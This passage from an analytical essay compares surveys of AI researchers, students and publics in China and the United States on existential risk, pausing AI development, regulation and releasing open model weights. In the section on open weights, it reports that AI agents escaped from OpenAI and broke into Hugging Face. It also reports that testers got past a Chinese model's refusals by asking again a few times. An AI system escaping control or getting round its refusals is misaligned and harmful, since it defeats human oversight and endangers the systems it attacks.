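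The 3.4 percent leaves out some closely related fears. Karanam, who sorted most of the replies for the survey team, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group, 4.0 percent, worried about the control of advanced AI or its alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims that people intend. Superintelligent or sentient systems came up in 2.0 percent of replies, unspecified fears about safety in 1.6 percent and human disempowerment in 1.0 percent. The five figures add up to 12 percent, but a reply could fall into as many as three categories, so this is an upper limit on the share of respondents who mentioned any of these fears. At least 88 percent wrote about something else. A few people who wrote about malicious use may also have had mass-casualty attacks in mind, though Karanam found that few who mentioned misuse gave any specific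 case.

### Why 5 percent and 3 percent can both be right

These two surveys' figures measure different things, though news coverage could easily make them seem to contradict each other. In one survey, the typical researcher gives a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the other, about 3 percent of researchers name extinction or a similar catastrophe as their main worry. The first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people, so they would not conflict even if the same people had answered both questions.

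A researcher might think that AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity this century and will almost certainly fill the next election with fake videos. Asked for her greatest worry, she may well say misinformation, because she has seen it happen, expects more soon, and may know someone it has harmed. If she multiplied the probability of each harm by its severity, she would probably put extinction first, since a 5 percent chance of losing everyone is an enormous expected loss. But few people choose their worries that way, and respondents weren't asked to.

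The AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this explanation. In 2023 the team showed respondents eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh. So the sample with the 5 percent median was most concerned about misinformation, which the UCL respondents also placed near the top of their list.

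So the UCL figure doesn't show that researchers think extinction is impossible, because a person could put its probability at 20 percent and still write about job losses, and the AI Impacts figure doesn't show that extinction is researchers' main worry. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, also shows that respondents thought it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than its benefits, a result that the 3 percent figure tends to obscure.

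Fifty-one percent of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of the others. If researchers in China still expect human-level AI sooner than Americans do, they might also be more likely to name such risks, all else being equal. Researchers could test this with the UCL data.

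### Trust in 2019 and mixed feelings in 2025

The article on ethics and governance mentioned earlier draws on a survey that is now dated. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran it in 2019, before ChatGPT and before Chinese companies had built competitive language models. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2 percent, lower than in any of the AI Impacts rounds, and the median for an extremely good one was 20 percent.

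Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents whom they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. Scientific and international organisations scored well, most Western technology companies received moderate trust, and Chinese technology companies, Facebook and national militaries received little. The low trust in Facebook and national militaries makes it hard to read the answers as a simple preference for the West. Because Chinese-educated researchers were a minority of the sample, the low score for Chinese companies mainly reflects outsiders' views and is weak evidence of what researchers in China thought of their own employers.

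Sixty-eight percent of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, compared with 49 percent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Most of the growth in support for safety research therefore seems to have happened before 2019, so ChatGPT's release can't account for it.

In 2025, Luye Bao and colleagues published a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as more robust than the AI Impacts survey. Bao and colleagues grouped respondents by the pattern of their answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 percent had no clear leaning, 20.6 percent were positive and 9.5 percent were sceptical. In a parallel survey of the public, 21.2 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

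In Zeng and Sun's poll, at least 46 percent both saw an existential risk and favoured development. A similar mixture was the most common attitude among the scientists whom Bao and colleagues reached, so Chinese politics or culture isn't needed to explain the poll's result. The questions are too different to compare the percentages from the two surveys, and O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of Bao's survey has no figures by country.

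### China and the West on the same questions

None of these surveys compares how researchers in China and the West rate the chance of catastrophe, which is the comparison that would matter most. Results from surveys that asked different questions are a poor substitute. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent of the 327 researchers in a 2022 survey of computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Zeng and Sun's figure of 68 percent doesn't show that their Chinese respondents were nearly twice as worried, because their question set no deadline. Someone could consistently answer yes to it and no to the other.

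The table below compares only answers to the same question in the same survey. In the AI Impacts rows, the four regional columns are based on where respondents took their first degree. Zeng and Sun's figure covers their whole sample, most of whom did not work in AI. An empty cell means that the results described here include no figure for it.

| Question | China | United States | Asia | North America | Everyone |
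|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance of HLMI (Grace and colleagues, 2016) | 28 | 76 | 30 | 74 | 45 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | | | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | | | 10% | 5% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome from HLMI (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | | | 15% | 10% | 10% |
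| Gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | | | | | 38% |
| Want safety research to have a higher priority (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | | | | | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | | | | | 2% |
| Name existential risk as their one greatest worry (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | | | | | 3.4% |
| See both high risks and high benefits (Bao and colleagues, 2025) | | | | | 40.9% |
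| Say that strong AI poses an existential risk (Zeng and Sun, 2021) | 68.4% | | | | |

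## Pausing and regulating AI: the 2023 poll and the 2024 student poll

Researchers' views on AI policy can't be reliably inferred from their estimates of catastrophic risk, since they may see some risk and still oppose a pause in AI development, or want strict laws for other reasons. Pollsters have twice asked people in China about such policies directly. In April 2023 Zeng's institute polled people on an open letter that called for a six-month pause, and a year later Corvino and Li put questions from American polls to students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Neither poll reached many people who build AI models.

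### The 2023 poll on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the letter on 29 March 2023. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Several people in mainland China and Hong Kong signed it, and the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* gives some of their reasons, not all of which were about catastrophe. One signatory thought AI was advancing so fast that people had only a couple of years left to prepare. Another disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for better coordination among the big companies developing large models. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, said that education needed time to adapt its homework and assessment.

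*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* reports that 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April, six days after the letter appeared. The table shows their answers. The head counts are inferred because the team published only percentages.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
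| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of either kind of pause outnumbered opponents by 187 to 173, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They wrote that large models were opaque, that people might lose control of them or misuse them, and that regulators could not keep up. Some feared for human existence. The team pooled opponents' comments with those of people who thought a pause would not be effective. Many in this combined group said that the benefits outweighed the harms or that a true stop was impossible. Others thought large models were overrated and that the country should not tilt its investment towards them. People in that last group might oppose a pause without having much faith in the companies that build the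 models.

The team paid special attention to people who work on large models, who had the most at stake. Over 27 percent of them, and of other AI and machine learning researchers, backed one of the two pauses. The team also gives a figure of 45.71 percent for opposition, but describes it in two incompatible ways. In one passage it is the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and in another it is the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause.

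The percentages fit the second wording better. Of 173 opponents, 79 would be 45.66 percent and 80 would be 46.24 percent, so no whole number gives 45.71 percent. But 32 out of 70 is 45.71 percent, and 57 out of 70 is 81.43 percent, the share of large-model practitioners who supported a mandatory safety framework. The group probably had 70 members, the smallest number that fits both percentages, though 140 would also fit.

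With 70 practitioners, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points on the 45.71 percent and about 9 on the 81.43 percent. The share of practitioners opposing a pause could therefore be anywhere from 34 to 57 percent, and even that range assumes a random sample, which this was not. Practitioners do seem to have been more likely than other respondents to oppose a pause. If 32 of the opponents worked on large models, the other 141 made up 28 percent of the remaining 496 respondents. The 17-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 12 points.

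Some of the poll's other figures call for caution. The team reports that 0.15 percent of participants saw large models as a dangerous tool of competition between nations, but 0.15 percent of 566 is less than one person. It also reports that all of the psychologists and cognitive scientists wanted a mandatory framework, and that 23.52 percent of them expected AI to affect society badly. Those shares seem to come from a group of only 17 people, 4 of whom expected bad effects.

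### How "would not work" changes the result

Nearly as many people thought a pause would not be effective (167) as opposed one. Some may have wanted a pause but expected it to fail because companies would cheat or six months was too short. Others may have disliked the idea anyway. Most pollsters don't offer this answer, so people with such doubts have to say yes, no or "not sure".

The poll would have produced very different headlines without it. Let *s* be the share of the 167 who would have said yes if they had to choose between yes and no. Then

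support = (187 + 167*s*) / 566

If all the doubtful respondents had said no, support would have been 33 percent and opposition 60 percent. If they had all said yes, support would have been 63 percent and opposition 31 percent. A bare majority for a pause would have required 58 percent of them to say yes. The answers are therefore consistent with a clear majority either for or against a pause. The fairest summary is the team's own, that about 30 percent were for, 30 percent against and 30 percent doubtful.

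The option also makes it hard to say whether opinion in China changed over the following year.

### The 2024 student poll

Corvino and Li (2024) collected 1,028 valid responses between 18 and 20 April 2024, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University. They recruited through Treehole (树洞), online platforms open only to each university's current students. They paid each respondent a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan, or about $0.40 to $2.80. Students gave their WeChat IDs to collect the money, which kept anyone from answering twice from one account. Corvino and Li also recorded IP addresses and asked for the respondent's university so they could discard responses from outsiders.

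About 60 percent of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but Corvino and Li had estimated beforehand that it was about 60 men to 40 women, so they did not weight the answers. The match suggests that the sample was representative by gender, but nonresponse could still have biased the results. Corvino and Li compare men with women and one university with the other, but they do not break the answers down by field of study, and their article does not show how many respondents were studying AI.

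They took most of their questions from American polls, especially one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and translated them into Chinese. Of the respondents, 35.16 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 43.29 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or uncertain.

Support for a pause in the 2024 student poll was about the same as the 33 percent in the 2023 poll, but opposition was 13 points higher, at 43 percent. This may not mean that attitudes hardened, because the student poll had no "would not work" option. If 72 of the 167 people who chose that option in 2023 had opposed the pause instead, opposition would have been 43 percent in that poll too. The two polls also sampled different kinds of people.

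In Corvino and Li's poll, just over 17 percent of students agreed that AI could threaten humanity with extinction, and 64 percent disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among several possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

The students' 17 percent is far below the 68 percent in Zeng and Sun's poll who said strong AI poses an existential risk. But only half of the students thought AI would ever become more intelligent than humans, and a third thought it would not, so some may have dismissed the threat only because they doubted AI would ever be that intelligent.

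Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank the risks of AI. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, 26.64 percent, a candid answer in a country with extensive state surveillance. Existential risk received the second most, but it fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li added up all the rankings. Apparently a minority of students ranked it first while many others ranked it low. Its high place here is consistent with misaligned AI coming last among the causes of extinction, because the two lists contain different items.

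### Support for a pause in the United States

American polls from the weeks after the letter found much more support for a pause. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults a question that mentioned the letter, its thousand signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll to test whether that wording had influenced the result. It randomly gave each of its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of the question. The first asked only whether they supported a pause, the second repeated the original text, and the third added the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research. Support ranged from 57 to 61 percent. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with about 333 people per version,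 a gap of up to about 7 points could have been due to chance.

Rethink Priorities also described both sides, and referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000. It found 51 percent in favour. The table compares these results with the Chinese ones.

| Poll | Who answered | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 69% | 13% | 18% |
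| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023, short question | About 333 US citizens | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, same dates, letter's case only | About 333 US citizens | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, same dates, both sides | About 333 US citizens | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Zeng's institute, April 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% | 36%, mostly "would not work" |
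| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% | 22% |

The 2023 Chinese poll does not show that people in China were less keen on a pause than Americans. Chinese support would have matched the 51 percent that Rethink Priorities found among Americans if 61 percent of those who chose "would not work" had answered yes to a plain question about a pause. Matching YouGov's 57 percent would have required 81 percent of them to say yes. The 61 percent is possible, but the 81 percent seems unlikely because many comments from this group treated a pause as pointless.

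The student result is a better sign of a real difference, because Corvino and Li offered much the same choices as the American pollsters. Part of the gap may come from the students' age and sex. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause, and about one and a half times as many men as women opposed it. A young sample that is 60 percent male should therefore be less supportive in any country. That can't explain the whole result, though, because supporters outnumbered opponents in every group that Rethink Priorities examined. Timing may also matter, as Corvino and Li point out that the proposal was no longer fresh in people's minds a year after the letter.

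The meaning of "pause" also varies between polls. In an American poll listed by AI Impacts, 49 percent supported a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research and 25 percent opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned the poll from YouGov. Neither Chinese question specified who would enforce the pause, which an engineer at Alibaba might want to know before answering.

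All of the American figures come from the general public, so they are a poor comparison for AI researchers in either country. Grace and colleagues provided a closer comparison in 2023 by asking AI researchers what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The researchers disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better. Because the question was about what would be desirable, even those who thought nobody could slow AI down could give a preference. The answers do not show how many would have signed the letter, but the disagreement suggests that Western researchers may also have been less enthusiastic about a pause than the American public.

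### Regulation

Regulation was far more popular than a pause in both Chinese polls. In 2023, Zeng's team asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Support was 90.81 percent overall, 81.43 percent among large-model practitioners and 93.22 percent among other AI and machine learning professionals. The last two figures match 57 of 70 people and 55 of 59, so the two groups together probably contained 129 people, less than a quarter of the sample.

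Most respondents who opposed a pause still supported regulation. Of the 173 opponents, 143 (82.66 percent) wanted the framework. Of the 70 practitioners, 32 opposed the pause and 57 supported the framework, so at least 19 did both. The question was too vague to support the team's inference that practitioners see such a framework as the way to solve the problem, because it did not describe what the framework would require or who would run it. An engineer could imagine a short checklist and a philosopher a licensing system, and both would say yes. The question also left out models that a company trains and uses only internally, although a pause on training would stop that work.

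The students were nearly as unanimous, with 85.3 percent agreeing and 6 percent disagreeing with Corvino and Li's statement that AI "should be regulated by the Chinese government". (Their article's opening summary misprints the 85 percent as 31.) The tendency of some poll respondents to agree with any statement they see can't be the main explanation, because the same students disagreed, by 60.7 percent to 25.68, with the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

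Americans gave a similar answer when the question was equally general. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 poll by Harris and MITRE in which 82 percent of American adults supported government regulation of AI. Support was lower when pollsters proposed a specific kind of regulator, a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in favour, and Monmouth University, which asked a very similar question a few months earlier, found 55 percent. With American results ranging from 55 to 82 percent, the students' 85 percent is not good evidence that Chinese people want regulation more than Americans do.

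A survey that used the same question in both countries found the opposite. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's country summaries (2025), 63 percent of respondents in China believed that AI regulation was needed, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

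The likely reason is that many people in China believe they already have it. Sixty-nine percent of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, compared with 29 percent of Americans, and 49 percent knew of laws or policies on AI in their own country, compared with 11 percent. China has regulated AI since 2021. A Chinese student who agrees that the government should regulate AI may be endorsing existing rules, while an American may be asking for new ones. We can't tell from either answer how strict the person wants the rules to be.

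The best American evidence on experts comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 1,013 AI experts, carried out between August and October 2024. Pew drew up a list of authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, whose subjects included technical research, business, policy and ethics. Participants had to live in the United States and confirm that their work related to AI. Pew did not weight the answers, because no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession, and McClain and colleagues say that the answers represent only the experts who responded.

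According to Pew's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), 56 percent of these experts worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21 percent were unsure, so at most 23 percent worried more about excessive regulation. The general public answered similarly. Fifty-three percent of the experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

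Pew's 56 percent and the 81 or 93 percent of Chinese AI professionals who supported a mandatory framework don't show that the Chinese are keener on rules, because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked people which way they feared the government would err, while Zeng's team asked whether they approved of rules in principle, which is much easier to agree to. Someone can support a mandatory framework and still worry that officials will take it too far. If Pew had asked its experts about an unspecified ethics and safety framework, most would probably have said yes.

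### Benefits against risks

China and the United States differ most on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Gillespie and colleagues asked, "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?" Some respondents answered about AI in general, and others about generative AI or AI in healthcare or hiring. In China, 69 percent said the benefits were greater, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Only 10 percent in China said the risks were greater, compared with 45 percent in the United States. The remaining 21 percent in China and 20 percent in the United States considered them balanced.

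The Chinese sample was better educated, more urban and younger than the country's population. Seventy-six percent had a university degree, and people over 65 made up 10 percent of the sample instead of 17. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but they did not adjust for living in a city. An earlier Ipsos survey, which Corvino and Li cite, found 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States in 2022, so the gap at least predates ChatGPT. Ipsos asked a different question, so the drop from 78 to 69 is not evidence that optimism has faded.

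The students were even more optimistic. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. American results vary widely by poll. Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent expected more good than harm, while Monmouth University found 9 percent. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities suggested that this may have made people imagine something frightening.

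People who are optimistic about AI can also worry about it. In the KPMG study, 67 percent of the Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries but only 8 points below the American figure. Among the students, 31 percent worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. Rethink Priorities found that 28 percent of American adults worried at least a fair amount, so on this question the Chinese students were at least as worried as the American public. People in the two countries seem to disagree more about the benefits than about the risks.

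In September 2026, China's state news agency Xinhua published a short item, *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, that attributes the same 69 percent figure to "a recent survey" it does not name. If Xinhua meant the KPMG study, the answers were about twenty months old by then.

The gap between the Chinese and American publics doesn't show that AI researchers in the two countries differ. In Pew's survey, 76 percent of American experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public, and 56 percent expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. On personal benefit, the American experts were closer to the Chinese public than to the American public, although Pew and KPMG worded their questions differently. A poll comparing researchers in China with ordinary Americans would therefore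 find a large gap even if researchers in the two countries agreed.

### How far students can stand in for researchers

Corvino and Li chose Tsinghua and Peking because many of their graduates will have influence in China and both have prominent AI programmes. They warn that the results do not apply to the wider population. It would also be a mistake, and a more tempting one, to apply the results to AI researchers, a profession that some of these students will join.

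In the 2023 poll, large-model practitioners were more likely than other respondents to oppose a pause, so the student sample, drawn from every department of two universities, might understate opposition among people who build the models. Researchers may also take superhuman AI more seriously than students do, and so might give more weight to its dangers. Half of the students thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, while over 76 percent of the AI scholars and developers in Zeng and Sun's poll considered strong AI achievable, although a person may think something achievable without expecting it to happen. These two differences would bias the student figures in opposite directions, so nobody can correct them by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

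In the student sample, Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking students to expect AI to surpass humans. Corvino and Li note that Tsinghua is more science-oriented and that its students reported knowing more about AI. Technical knowledge might make students more sceptical, but the two universities differ in many other ways.

Employment may change people's views as well. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. If the same holds in China, students who join ByteDance or DeepSeek may change their opinion of the company's safety work more than their opinion of government regulation. But Pew did not follow anyone from one sector to the other, and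 people who trust companies may simply be more willing to work for them.

The student poll is most useful as evidence about the people Chinese laboratories recruit from. In April 2024, many students at China's two most selective universities were hopeful about AI, wanted the state to regulate it and opposed stopping it. If a quarter of the 1,028 respondents were studying AI or computer science, that would be 257 people, more than three times the likely number of large-model practitioners in the 2023 poll. Separate figures for them would give a better idea of the next generation of researchers than the combined figures do.

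## Open release: what researchers say about its risks

Pollsters have seldom asked AI researchers whether companies should be allowed to publish their models' weights. Most respondents to the 2023 Chinese poll wanted a mandatory safety framework, but such a framework could either allow or forbid this. A search found no poll of Chinese developers about open weights and misuse, though one may exist. The closest figures come from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and all the more recent evidence is what Chinese developers and scholars have said in public or to visitors.

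### Sharing and review in 2019

Zhang and colleagues asked two relevant questions, one of them about pre-publication review. They defined this as a discussion of a paper's ethical implications that includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour and can change what they publish. Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should hold such reviews for work that might do harm, 33 percent disagreed and 6 percent didn't know. Zhang and colleagues did not publish these answers by region.

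The other question was how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven, chosen at random, from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that sharing is encouraged, and a 4 that researchers need a very strong reason not to share. Eighty-four percent gave a 5 to a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 percent gave one to the trained model, the item closest to what people now call open weights.

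The table shows average ratings by where respondents took their first degree, with the number of answers in brackets. Asia includes China, and North America includes the United States.

| First degree | Trained model | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.67 (18) | 3.72 (25) | 3.36 (25) |
| United States | 3.25 (30) | 3.40 (35) | 3.30 (46) |
| Asia | 4.04 (45) | 3.92 (50) | 3.61 (57) |
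| North America | 3.16 (34) | 3.40 (40) | 3.45 (53) |
| Europe | 3.29 (41) | 3.94 (33) | 3.67 (33) |
| Everyone | 3.46 (143) | 3.74 (143) | 3.54 (173) |

Chinese-educated researchers were slightly more in favour of sharing trained models than American-educated ones, but the gap of 0.42 could easily be due to chance. The standard errors, which measure how far a sample's average typically falls from the true one, were 0.29 and 0.18. The 95% margin of error for the difference is therefore about 0.67 (1.96 × √(0.29² + 0.18²)), which is larger than the gap.

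The gap of 0.88 between Asia and North America is larger than its margin of error of about 0.46, but researchers from China contributed little to it. The other 27 respondents educated in Asia average about 4.3, so the strongest support for sharing models came from people educated elsewhere in Asia. Most of the 18 respondents educated in China probably didn't work there. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in the American and Chinese militaries only if a respondent did research in one of the two countries, and just 10 of the 126 answers came from China.

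Respondents who gave AI safety a higher priority were more likely to support pre-publication review, but they were no less willing to share their work. In 2019, researchers concerned about safety seem to have wanted work checked before publication rather than kept secret.

Trained models were also much weaker in 2019. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages because it feared malicious use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. Someone who in 2019 wanted researchers to share every trained model might not want Moonshot to share K3.

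### Why Chinese companies release their models

People from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, three of China's main open-weight developers, gave talks at AGI-Next, the Beijing event that included the January 2026 panel ChinaTalk translated. They described open release mostly as a service to users and a source of useful feedback.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said his team released one small model because a junior colleague pointed out that many students couldn't afford to experiment on larger ones. Phone manufacturers then asked for intermediate sizes. Outside developers also helped the team by noticing that when an image model removed someone from a photograph, it slightly shifted the other people. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, praised the sharing of knowledge, code and models, and expected more of it in healthcare and finance.

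Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that open releases might make people think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, when the gap might be widening because most American models are closed. That is a separate concern from whether open release is dangerous. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist, came closest to discussing misuse in his closing remarks. He wanted AI to be as widely available as water or electricity, and thought that governing researchers and users mattered more than governing machines.

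ChinaTalk's translation, which covers about half of the transcript, contains no discussion of people misusing released weights. The speakers may have raised it in the other half, but they had little occasion to, because the moderator's topics were business models, the next technical breakthrough, AI agents and China's chances of leading the field.

Commercial motives come up more openly in Cheung and Wang's China Brief article, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It quotes Li Zixuan, who runs product strategy at Zhipu. He said that Zhipu's best model was closed in 2024, but that the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from it. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's paid service unless the company was open.

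By contrast, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. At Alibaba, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, the technical team wanted to release all the weights, while managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba then kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed. The company returned to open release with Qwen 3.8, which it announced two days after Xi Jinping praised openness at the Shanghai conference in July. Any Alibaba engineer who told a pollster in the spring that the company should publish everything might have been taking a side in that dispute.

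### Defenders, attackers and copies

Chinese developers also argue that open weights help cybersecurity teams, and The Straits Times reports a case that supports this. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face said it analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This is only one case, though, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models.

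A model that rarely refuses helps people who write malicious code as well as the defenders who study it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GLM-5.2 matched the offensive cyber abilities of closed models released only four months earlier. The institute also got past the refusals of another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again a few times, ASPI reports.

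The main objection to open release is that a company cannot recall weights once it has published them, and neither the company nor the regulator can see where modified copies go. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Gu Lingyun, of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology, raised this objection at a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. But at the same meeting he also described open weights as infrastructure with implications for national sovereignty, because a country that holds the weights doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. A yes-or-no question about open release couldn't record both views.

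A senior machine learning engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which does have it, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable for attacks that need a lot of computing. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a few good answers might matter more than scale and an attacker could rent access from a company that hosts the model. It also doesn't cover attacks that harm people in other countries without threatening China.

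Some Chinese researchers and officials seem to doubt that open release is irreversible. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) describes a two-week visit in July by the podcast's American host, who promised not to name the people he met. He came away thinking that they were comfortable with open release partly because the authorities could withdraw a model inside China by pressing cloud providers to drop it, removing it from websites and perhaps finding hidden servers by their electricity use. He considers this plausible but thinks his hosts overlook that no other government could do the same and that a pathogen made abroad could still reach China. The reasoning he attributes to them is his own summary of private conversations, and the episode's sponsor was Anthropic, which sells closed models.

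Chinese experts gave Webster another reason not to worry. They said that because American models are ahead, Americans will probably run into any new danger first, which could give Beijing time to block the next release. This works only while the lag is long enough for officials to notice the danger and act, and the four-month gap in cyber abilities leaves little time. It also doesn't help with dangers that people discover in a model after its release.

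The firmest proposals for limiting open release come from scholars outside the labs. Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state fund, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed.

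### The Western argument

Western researchers are divided too. In the 2019 survey, where 87 percent of respondents worked in North America or Europe, a third of those who answered the question on pre-publication review opposed it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a system of levels much like Chen's, but it would let developers release a model more openly as they show that it is safe. Chen would sort models by their importance to the state, which could keep a harmless but strategically valuable model closed.

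Researchers at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, say nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so some release decisions will be wrong, and a model that passes a bad test will spread worldwide. Gu also said in Beijing that released models cannot be recalled. Others worry less about open weights themselves. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that safety depends on who runs the server, not on who made the model. She was answering American companies' fears about data going to China, which a downloaded model can avoid, so someone who shares her view could still think that releasing weights helps terrorists.

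### Three attitudes that polls should separate

People can support "open source" for different reasons. They may support open science, in which researchers share their methods, code and data so that others can check and extend their work. They may want their own company to release its weights, perhaps because it brings customers. Or they may believe that release is safe however capable the model becomes. Someone can support open weights without supporting open science, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers who release weights also share their training data and code.

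None of the Chinese speakers quoted above claimed that release would be safe at every level of capability. Lin and Li explained why their companies publish models. The Zhipu engineer and Webster's contacts based their arguments on today's computing costs and the American lead. If either changed, they could change their minds without contradicting themselves.

These questions would tell the attitudes apart:

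1. Open science: "When researchers publish a paper about an AI system, how openly should they share its code and training data?" (Always; unless there is a strong reason not to; only if they wish; not sure)
2. Their own company's weights: "If regulations allowed it, should your employer publish the weights of its most capable model within the next year?" (Yes; no; not sure; my employer doesn't develop models)
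3. Safety at any capability: "Could an AI model become so capable that publishing its weights would create a serious risk of mass deaths?" (Yes, and some existing models already are; yes, but no existing model is; no; not sure)

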